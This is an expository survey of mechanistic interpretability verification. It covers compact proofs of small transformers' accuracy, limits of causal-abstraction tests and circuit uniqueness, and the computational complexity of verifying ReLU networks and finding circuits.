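Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which ARC funded. Each of their proofs combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program reads a network's weights and returns a number. The argument shows that this number is at most the network's true accuracy, for every network with the same architecture. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run, because the argument is short by comparison.

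Two such programs require no understanding of the network. One always returns 0, a true but useless lower bound. The other enumerates every input, which gives the exact accuracy but requires the most computation. Gross and colleagues looked for proofs between these extremes.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random seed to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

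Each model has a single attention head, which gives each of the four numbers a score, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and passes on a weighted average of information about the numbers. Gross and colleagues examined the trained weights and found that a number's score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in its value. The attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, so 41 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 40. The model then copies the number that received the most attention into its output. The order of the numbers and a direct path that bypasses the attention head have little effect.

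### From brute force to subcubic proofs

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million lists, which takes about $2^{47}$ operations.

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average, which can never be more extreme than its most extreme term. Gross and colleagues prove a version of this fact that lets them replace each list with simpler ones. The simpler lists contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (which influences all the scores) and one other. For the list 17, 42, 5, 23, the program checks lists such as 17, 42, 17, 23 and 5, 42, 5, 23. If the model outputs 42 for all the simpler lists, it also outputs 42 for the original. The program assumes the worst possible order of the numbers, and it computes the tables of scores once instead of running the whole model for each case. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary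 size, and the proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force.

A program that runs in less than cubic time cannot examine every combination of three numbers. The subcubic proofs therefore assume that every number far enough below the largest does as much damage as the worst of them. The program counts the model as wrong on any list that contains a number close to the largest but not equal to it. It also bounds some parts of the model separately, even though they act together. Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants of this approach, bringing the total to 102 proof strategies.

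| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Subcubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Subcubic, with a simplified table of attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| The same, without multiplying out the errors in that table | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

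The computation saved grows quickly with the length of the list. For models that read 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training the language model GPT-3 took. The cubic proof takes about $2^{29}$ operations, finishes in under two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### How Gross and colleagues measured understanding

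The last column of the table is the paper's measure of what a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behavior fully, assuming the model really has the structure used in the proof. The brute-force proof uses no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores to look up for each of the $64^4$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ numbers in total. The cubic proof leaves little more than the entries of a few 64-by-64 tables.

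Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive. The correlation follows partly from the measure itself, because a proof that has to look up more numbers usually takes more operations.

Another test avoids this problem by comparing proofs of the same length. Some subcubic proofs assume that each entry in the 64-by-64 table of attention scores is one number for its row times one number for its column. The tables in the trained models nearly fit this form, some more closely than others. In the simplest version of the proof, differences in fit account for 41% of the variation in the guarantees. An accurate description of the mechanism therefore leads to a better guarantee even when it doesn't shorten the proof.

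### Why the guarantees get weaker

Overall, the proofs that use more understanding of the model give weaker guarantees, because they simplify the model more and must allow for the worst-case error from each simplification.

The table of attention scores shows how quickly these bounds grow. It is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues remove the main patterns from each matrix, and what remains looks like noise. They need to know how much the product of the four remainders can change the difference between two scores in the same row. For one of their models, different methods gave these answers:

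| Method | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply out the remainders and read off the largest difference | 1.85 (exact) |
| Multiply out some of them and bound the rest | 5.7 |
| Use the most that the whole product can stretch any list of numbers | 10.7 |
| Use the most that each matrix can stretch a list, and multiply the four results | 43 |
| Bound the differences one matrix at a time, without multiplying any together | 97 |
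| Use the overall size of each matrix (its Frobenius norm) | 2,732 |

The four matrices can stretch a list by factors of up to about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30. But their product stretches no list by a factor of more than 7.6, because the list that one matrix stretches most is not the list that the next one stretches most. A proof that never multiplies the matrices together cannot rule out a list that is stretched by the maximum factor at every step.

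A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, connects these errors to the guarantees. On the scale of this table, increasing the difference between two numbers by one changes the score by about 7, so the true error of 1.85 is harmless. But with a bound of 97, the program cannot rule out that noise reverses the order of two numbers up to 13 apart. It therefore cannot certify any list that contains a number within 13 of the largest, apart from copies of the largest itself. This leaves about $(51/64)^4$, or 40%, of the lists. The proofs that bound the error this way guarantee 31.6% on average.

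Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors do not accumulate. If so, better interpretability would not remove the problem, because there would be no further structure to find. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates.

### What ARC's estimate gives up

ARC released such an estimate for the same type of model. Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, describes how it works on a transformer that reads ten different numbers between 1 and 64. The method estimates the average probability that the model gives to the right answer across about $5 \times 10^{17}$ possible inputs.

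The estimator goes through each possible value of the largest number. For each value, it computes the distribution of the attention scores, then of the attention weights, then of the output scores, and finally the probability of the right answer. It stores each distribution as ten numbers, the averages of its ten equal parts. When it combines several quantities, it treats them as independent unless it has already accounted for a connection between them. The calculation takes about three seconds.

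For a well-trained model whose true score was 0.99990, the estimate was 0.99992. Wu also made 100 damaged copies of the model by adding random noise to every weight. For these, the estimates were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. According to the Alignment Research Center, estimates of this kind come much closer to the truth than the proofs' lower bounds do, because they approximate the error terms instead of bounding them. (The figures are not directly comparable, since the proofs allow repeated numbers and count only whether the top answer is right.)

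A correct proof can never overstate a model's accuracy. The estimates that were too high show that ARC gives up this guarantee. Wu's estimate has no limit on its error. Storing each distribution in more parts also consistently lowers the estimate, even though that choice has nothing to do with the model.

Wu had not calculated the total surprise of this explanation, but strongly suspected that it was too high by ARC's standard for full understanding.

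### Modular addition

Gross and colleagues' models consist of little more than an attention head. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The transformers it studies add two numbers modulo 59, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that such models represent numbers as angles, and that the neurons double these angles. They had established the doubling by running the layer on every possible pair of numbers, which doesn't explain how the layer does it.

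Yip and colleagues found that each neuron contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Added together, the rectangles approximate the whole area, and calculus gives an exact formula for that area:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to be added, $c$ is a possible answer, and $k$ sets how fast the angle turns as a number increases. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. The part of the curve that matters for the error is no steeper than 2 for any input. The positions and widths of the rectangles therefore give a bound on the error that holds for all inputs, and computing it takes time at most proportional to the number of weights.

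For the four values of $k$ used by Yip and colleagues' main model, the program guaranteed upper bounds on the relative error that ranged from 48% to 70%. Enumeration showed that the actual error was between 3% and 5%. Gaps and overlaps between the rectangles partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues know of no computationally efficient way to calculate by how much. These error figures measure how well the rectangles approximate the area and do not directly measure how often the model is right.

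Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 more models. Where the rectangles approximated the area well, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound that doesn't use the rectangles' positions. Using the interpretation therefore roughly halved the bound. However, they treat any bound below 100% as some evidence for an interpretation, and the naive bound is already below 100%.

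### Combining shuffles

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tested whether researchers can use proofs to choose between rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two shuffles of five objects into the single shuffle that has the same effect. There are 120 shuffles, which makes 14,400 possible input pairs.

Their verifier V reads the network and an advice string π, and returns a guaranteed accuracy. V is sound, so a false explanation can never raise the guarantee above the truth. In their own explanation, π assigns each neuron a role in a symmetric calculation. V then proceeds in four steps:

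- It builds an idealized network in which every neuron plays its role exactly.
- It runs the idealized network once to find how far the right answer's score exceeds the others. Because of the symmetry, this margin is the same for all 14,400 inputs.
- For each input, it bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
- It counts the inputs for which this difference is smaller than the margin.

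V took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for enumeration. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but 0% for about half. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee departed from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. The average guarantee among the 55 networks without such departures was 91.7%.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also wrote a verifier based on an earlier explanation, which groups shuffles that affect a neuron in the same way. It guaranteed 0% for every network. The earlier explanation correctly describes individual neurons but leaves open how they combine, and V has to allow for the worst case in everything left open. Turning an informal explanation into a verifier also requires judgment, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A good guarantee is therefore strong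 evidence for an explanation, but a bad one is only weak evidence against it.

### Attempts to reach language models

People wrote all of these proofs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to produce them automatically, using a crosscoder. This is an auxiliary network that describes the activity in many layers of a model with a single list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The proof replaces each layer's activity with the crosscoder's description and keeps track of the error:

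$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l.$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the bound on the error after layer $l$, $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference, and $\delta_l$ is the new error the layer adds. If each of four layers can triple a difference, the bound multiplies any error from before them by 81. In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the resulting guarantee is vacuous for the whole model, though not for a single layer of neurons.

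Much of the new error arises when several features act on the same neuron. The researchers trained crosscoders to penalize this overlap. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full description's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. The penalty makes the description easier to reason about, but it doesn't change the language model or yet provide a guarantee about that model.

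*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) can handle pretrained transformers because it proves a narrower claim than a compact proof does. It takes an observation about an attention head on one input, such as which word pieces receive the most attention, and proves that the observation still holds when the input changes by a limited amount. The proof does not cover larger changes, whereas a compact proof bounds accuracy over the whole input space.

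### Does a shorter proof explain more?

A proof's length is informative only alongside the accuracy it guarantees, because the shortest proof shows only that accuracy is at least 0%. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that compact proofs assess both the simplicity and the accuracy of an explanation, and that a useful guarantee generally requires an account of the mechanism. The results for the largest-number models only partly support this.

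By far the largest saving, from $2^{47}$ to $2^{25}$ operations, comes mainly from the way attention computes averages. The cubic program works for any transformer with the same architecture, even one with random weights, though the guarantee would then be low. The 95.3% guarantee depends on training, but the program's speed explains little about what this network learned.

Some improvements come from better algebra. When two parts of the model depend on the same number, bounding them separately can combine worst cases that cannot occur together. One of Gross and colleagues' techniques moves the average of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. This raises the subcubic guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations and unexplained dimensions. It works because one part varies little in a certain direction, which is a fact about the network but hardly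 explains how it finds the largest number.

Gross and colleagues acknowledge that most of their proofs reveal little about what the model is doing. They think the only exceptions are the proofs that simplify the table of attention scores, which show that the model pays more attention to larger numbers. At this model size, however, those proofs are no shorter than the ordinary subcubic proof, and their guarantee is slightly worse. Even they do not need the fact that attention scores rise almost evenly from 0 to 63, because the program can read the scores from the table. Gross and colleagues therefore would not expect an automated search for compact proofs to uncover this pattern, although it is the simplest description of how the model works.

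## Do causal tests of an explanation fail in the same way?

A compact proof establishes how well a network performs, but it need not follow the steps the network takes. Many interpretability researchers therefore test explanations by intervening on those steps. They propose a simpler algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network, and check whether changing a variable affects the output in the same way as changing the matching part. If it does, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to describe many existing interpretability methods in a common language.

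Causal tests can become empty for much the same reason as the definitions in earlier sections. If nothing limits how complicated the matching can be, it can work as a lookup table.

### A network with two inputs

Suppose a network reads two bits and outputs TRUE if they differ, a function known as XOR. It has two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

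and outputs TRUE if $h_1 - 2h_2$ is above one half. The proposed algorithm has a variable A, which is true if both bits are 1. It outputs TRUE if at least one bit is 1 and A is false. We match A to $h_2$.

An interchange intervention tests this match with two inputs, called the base and the source. We run the algorithm on the base but give A the value it has on the source, and do the same with $h_2$ in the network. If the base is (1, 0) and the source is (1, 1), A changes from false to true, so the algorithm's output changes from TRUE to FALSE. In the network, $h_2$ changes from 0 to 1 and $h_1 - 2h_2$ falls from 1 to −1, so the network's output also changes to FALSE. The algorithm and the network agree for all 16 pairs of base and source.

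A rival algorithm copies $x_1$ into a variable B and outputs TRUE if B differs from $x_2$. It gives the right output on all four inputs, but we cannot match B to anything in the hidden layer. Both hidden neurons have the same values for (0, 1) as for (1, 0), so the layer doesn't store $x_1$. The causal test can therefore distinguish two algorithms with identical output tables.

The general condition, as stated by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, is

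$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding intervention. The function τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's.

Large networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function φ, the alignment map, to a layer's activations and match the algorithm's variables to the coordinates of the result. Distributed alignment search trains φ so that the network agrees with the algorithm after interventions. The share of interventions on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. Most studies allow only linear maps such as rotations, which assumes that the network stores information along straight directions.

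### What an unrestricted map can do

Nothing in the definition requires φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
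- In every layer, each possible output results from some pattern of activations.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own neuron in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

A small change to the XOR network, which is not from the paper, shows how the proof works. Add a third hidden neuron that copies $x_1$ and has no outgoing connections. This doesn't affect the output, but the four inputs now produce four different hidden states. An unrestricted φ can then make the rival algorithm pass:

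- φ gives each hidden state a code number and writes it in every coordinate. One coordinate stands for B.
- An interchange intervention copies B's coordinate from the source and keeps the others from the base. The result identifies both inputs.
- The inverse of φ then turns this result back into a hidden state. If the base and source are the same, it must return the original hidden state. For each of the other 12 pairs, it returns an unused hidden state that makes the network give the rival algorithm's output.

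Although the network never uses the neuron that stores $x_1$, the rival algorithm now agrees with the network on all 16 pairs because φ supplies the answers, which had to be built into φ in advance.

With one variable and $N$ inputs, this table covers $N^2$ pairs, whereas a table of the network's outputs has only $N$ entries. If the input space is finite, someone could in principle write the whole table down. Unlike enumeration, the proof also covers the infinite set of all finite texts, because there are more real numbers than texts, so φ always has enough codes and unused states. The proof doesn't cover inputs that vary continuously.

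An advice string of unlimited length has the same loophole. A size limit proportional to the network's size would exclude the table once $N^2$ was much larger than the number of parameters. It would not exclude every misleading map, since the maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments were neural networks of moderate size.

### Matching algorithms to random networks

Sutter and colleagues first tested small networks that read two pairs of number lists and decide whether the lists are equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, an algorithm that checks each pair for equality matched the early layers well but the third layer poorly. With nonlinear maps, it matched every layer almost perfectly. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy.

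They also tested Pythia language models on sentences about two people. After a text that introduces Juana and Kristi, "Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

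The clearest test used networks trained to follow a known algorithm. The formulas "(a AND b) OR (b AND c)" and "b AND (a OR c)" always give the same result, but their intermediate steps differ. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to store the values of the first formula's two brackets in its second layer. When they tested that layer with linear maps, the first formula's algorithm reached nearly 100% accuracy and the second's about 75%. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost disappeared.

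Training doesn't always find the map that the theorem guarantees. In the task with four lists, an algorithm that copies the first list scored near 50%, no better than guessing, with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, because the hidden layers seem to contain the first list.

### When every candidate can be checked

Restricting the map doesn't ensure that only one explanation passes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections run as a separate network.

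They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the activations, and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from just two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that matched their variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

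The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median number of circuit interpretations | Median number of perfect matches to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The figures for circuit interpretations are undercounts because that search left out the largest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates.

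XOR has four input patterns, so Méloux and colleagues could run every circuit on all of them with very little compute. Complete checking showed which explanations were valid but gave no reason to prefer one of them. This problem differs from the one that enumeration causes elsewhere, and neither more computing power nor a tighter time limit on the checker would solve it.

Having many valid explanations is not in itself a defect for ARC's purposes, because completeness requires only that some advice string be accepted, and two different strings may lead to the same correct estimate. But having many is a problem for anyone who claims to have found *the* algorithm that a network uses.

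Larger networks seem to have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence of the problem in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models, and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

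### Simpler maps and new inputs

One could respond to the theorem by limiting φ's complexity, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the limit, since some networks appear to store information nonlinearly. They compare this problem to an older debate about probes, small models trained to read a fact from a network's activations. A complex probe may memorize the answers. One proposal was to score probes by their description length, much as surprise accounting scores explanations. A table φ would score badly because it needs about one bit for each yes-or-no result it predicts.

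A causal test can mislead even when it uses only a linear map. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested for a rule that English doesn't have, in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". A language model may have one direction in its activations that separates men from women, and an unrelated direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two into one coordinate. Copying this coordinate from a sentence about a woman then pushes the model toward a plural verb, as if gender controlled the verb. They prove that such a map exists whenever both directions exist and the activations are separated clearly enough. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

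Other false features are more plausible than the rule about gender. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same method found a coordinate that seemed to represent carrying the one in two-digit addition. Copying its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and interventions of this kind often worked. But removing the two dimensions that the map used only lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model hardly seems to need them, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

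*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests further restrictions, such as matching each variable to a separate group of neurons and intervening on several variables at once, but says these reduce the problem without eliminating it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) limits how much its linear maps can stretch activations, but notes that the match between a network and an algorithm is still not unique.

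A second reply is to test the map on inputs it was not trained on, since a lookup table has no entries for them. Geiger and colleagues also argue that it is best to study which maps to admit together with generalization and prediction. The Pythia experiments give this reply some support. The test sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues switched to new names, the nonlinear map failed on the random model but still worked perfectly on the trained one.

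Testing on new inputs doesn't expose every false explanation, though. The maps for gender and for carrying the one also worked on held-out examples, because the directions they join exist for new inputs too. The XOR network has no new input patterns to test.

### Accepting several explanations

We could also accept more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An explanation might be good enough if it lets us predict and control the network. They also consider choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this did not narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

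Accepting several explanations is safe only if they agree wherever we use them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested this for circuits produced by different but defensible choices of method, and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. In a task such as detecting camera tampering, two circuits that agree on all past cases could disagree on the next one.

### Circuits with guarantees

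Proofs can at least show that a circuit agrees with the network on inputs nobody has tried. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a network and a candidate circuit so that both read the same input. A verification program then tries to prove that their outputs differ by no more than a set amount for every input within a small distance of chosen images. It bounds the outputs over the whole region, so it can cover infinitely many inputs without running each one.

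They removed parts from small image-recognition networks for as long as the remaining circuit passed a test, which was either a check on sampled inputs or a proof. All circuits found with proofs hold throughout the region. The table shows how often circuits found by sampling hold throughout it.

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Time with sampling | Time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
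| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

The guarantee covers only images inside these regions, and nearly all possible images lie outside them. Current verification programs also cannot handle the largest models.

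Another guarantee comes from Hadad and colleagues, who can prove that a circuit keeps working on the chosen images whatever values the parts left out of it take, as long as inputs in the region can produce those values. Researchers usually replace the activations of those parts with zeros or averages, and the choice can change the conclusions. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

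*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that its method will return the same circuit if someone makes a limited number of changes to the set of examples. This makes the result more stable but does not prove that the circuit agrees with the network on other inputs.

None of these guarantees makes a circuit unique, not even a guarantee that covers every input. Hadad and colleagues describe a network with two input bits and six parts, which compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0 (⊕ means XOR). The network combines all six with XOR, and everything cancels except $x_2$. Of the 64 subsets of parts, 16 give the right output on all four inputs (the counts are not from the paper). Five of these 16 contain no smaller subset that also works: the first part alone, and four pairs that combine a copy of $x_1$ with a copy of $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Choosing the smallest circuit selects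 the first part, although the network also computes the other five and uses them in its output.

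## How hard is checking when enumeration is ruled out?

Complexity theory partly explains why verification programs, such as the one Hadad and colleagues used, only handle small networks. Some results concern checking a claim about a network, while others concern finding an explanation or deciding whether a short one exists. A question can be easy in one of these forms and hard in another.

### Verifying a ReLU network

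The basic verification question is whether a network's output stays below a threshold for every input in some region. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-hard for ReLU networks, which makes the verification question coNP-hard.

A simple reduction from 3-SAT, which is not theirs, shows why. Take a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ conditions, each on three different variables. Give the network one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 0 standing for FALSE and 1 for TRUE, and one hidden neuron for each condition. For "$x_1$ OR NOT $x_2$ OR $x_3$", the neuron computes

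$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3).$$

This is 1 for the assignment (0, 1, 0), which breaks the condition, and 0 for the other seven assignments. Setting every variable to one half would also give 0, although one half is neither TRUE nor FALSE. To penalize such values, two more neurons per variable compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$, the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The network's output is minus the sum of all these penalties.

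The output is 0 at any assignment that satisfies the formula. If no assignment does, the output is at most −1 for every input, because the assignment nearest to the input violates some condition, and moving from that assignment to the input adds at least as much in distance penalties as it removes from the penalty for that condition. So the output stays below −1/2 for every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and a fast verification algorithm would also decide 3-SAT.

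This network has a single hidden layer of $m + 2n$ neurons. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one layer. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves coNP-hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output. This result holds for any threshold and any set of inputs that contains an open region.

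*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) considers networks whose weights are chosen by an adversary and then randomly perturbed. It concludes that verification remains hard, which suggests that the difficulty does not depend on delicately chosen weights. The result tells us little about trained networks, because the noise is still added to the worst network the adversary can find.

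These results are about deciding a property without an explanation. As with the circuit property in ARC's conjecture, they also make it unlikely that every safe network has a short π that a fast and perfectly sound V would accept.

### Networks with few inputs

The reduction needs one network input for each variable. With few inputs, verification can be quick even when the network has many neurons. Each ReLU neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two inputs. A network with one hidden layer is linear in each region between these boundaries, so V can find its largest output there by linear programming, which takes polynomial time.

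A hundred neurons have $2^{100}$ possible on-off patterns. But if the network has only two inputs, the neurons' hundred boundary lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so most of the patterns never occur. V can check every region, even though the plane contains infinitely many inputs.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives algorithms that decide whether any input to a network gives a positive output. They take time $N^{(\ell-1)d + O(1)}$ for a network with $\ell$ layers and $d$ inputs, where $N$ here is the number of bits needed to write the network down. This is polynomial time for a fixed number of layers and inputs, but the exponent is at least 784 for a network that reads 784 pixels.

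### Finding and checking circuits

Interpretability researchers more often ask which parts of a network produce a behavior. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyzed many versions of this question in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They found that many versions are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, even to approximate, but that some less ambitious ones are tractable.

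The table below uses a simpler setting than theirs. The network is a Boolean circuit of $s$ gates, a subcircuit keeps some of them, and every removed gate outputs FALSE. The class in the last row, $\Sigma_2^p$, contains questions of the form "is there a short string $x$ such that a quick test on $x$ and $y$ succeeds for every short string $y$?" It includes both NP and coNP.

| Question | What it concerns | Difficulty |
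|---|---|---|
| Does this subcircuit agree with the network on one given input? | Checking | Polynomial: one run of each |
| Does it agree on every input? | Checking | coNP-complete |
| Find a subcircuit that agrees on one input and from which no single gate can go | Finding | Polynomial: at most $s^2$ runs |
| Is there a subcircuit of at most $k$ gates that agrees on one input? | Existence of a short one | NP-complete |
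| Is there one of at most $k$ gates that agrees on every input? | Existence of a short one | In $\Sigma_2^p$; at least as hard as NP and coNP |

The coNP-hardness in the second row follows from a subcircuit with no gates, which always outputs FALSE. This subcircuit agrees with the network on every input exactly when the network never outputs TRUE.

The argument for the fourth row uses the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. Given a map of towns and roads, the problem is to find the fewest towns that include at least one end of every road. The corresponding circuit has one gate per town that copies the circuit's single input bit, one OR gate per road that reads the gates of its two towns, and a final AND gate that reads all the road gates. When the input is TRUE, the circuit outputs TRUE. A subcircuit that does the same must keep the AND gate, every road gate, and enough town gates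 to cover every road. Finding the smallest such subcircuit therefore means solving the vertex cover problem. Only one input has to be checked, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of possible subcircuits.

The problem in the third row is easy because it only requires a subcircuit from which no single gate can be removed. An algorithm can try removing each gate in turn, keep any removal that leaves the output unchanged, and stop when no removal works. But suppose the map has a central town with roads to 100 others. If the algorithm removes the central town first, it must keep all the others and ends with 201 gates, although 102 would do. Removing any gate from either subcircuit would change the output, so a circuit pruned this way can be much larger than the shortest explanation.

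### Which inputs matter

Other explanations list features of the input. A local explanation is a set of features whose values in one input are enough to determine the output, whatever values the other features take. A global explanation is a set that is enough for every input. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compared how hard it is to select small sets of each kind. The local task is harder than the global one for neural networks, but easier for linear models.

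The first result holds because the smallest global explanation is unique, consisting of exactly the features that ever affect the output. In the earlier circuit with 100 input bits, only ten matter. Ten pairs of inputs can refute the claim that nine bits are enough, one pair for each bit that matters, where the two inputs differ only in that bit and give different outputs. Checking them takes 20 runs. A "no" always has a short certificate like this, so the question "are $k$ features enough globally?" is in coNP. For one particular input, different sets of features may be enough, so the local question is whether some small set works for every setting of the other features, which has the form of $\Sigma_2^p$.

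A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold. To explain one positive output, we can fix the features that could lower the sum most, one after another, until the rest can no longer change the result. But to check whether a feature can ever change the output, we may have to determine whether some of the other weights add up to a given total, which is an NP-complete problem. For example, suppose four input bits have weights 3, 5, 9 and 1, and the model outputs TRUE when the sum is at least 13. The last bit matters only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 12, as 3 and 9 do.

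These results are about finding small sets and deciding whether they exist, but the global case also affects checking. ARC wants π to be able to state that 90 of a circuit's 100 input bits don't matter. Deciding whether such a statement is true is coNP-hard in general. The matching sampling principle avoids this difficulty by assuming that the advice is correct. A verifier that must reject false advice would need further evidence, such as a list of the places in the circuit where the influence of those bits cancels.

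### The refuted hypothesis

A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would make P equal to NP, but NP-hardness alone gives no specific running time. To get specific lower bounds, researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps on some formulas with $n$ variables. That is as many steps as trying every assignment to a fixed fraction of the variables. The algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in October 2026 refute ETH. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's with no human input. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since written an 18-page elementary proof.

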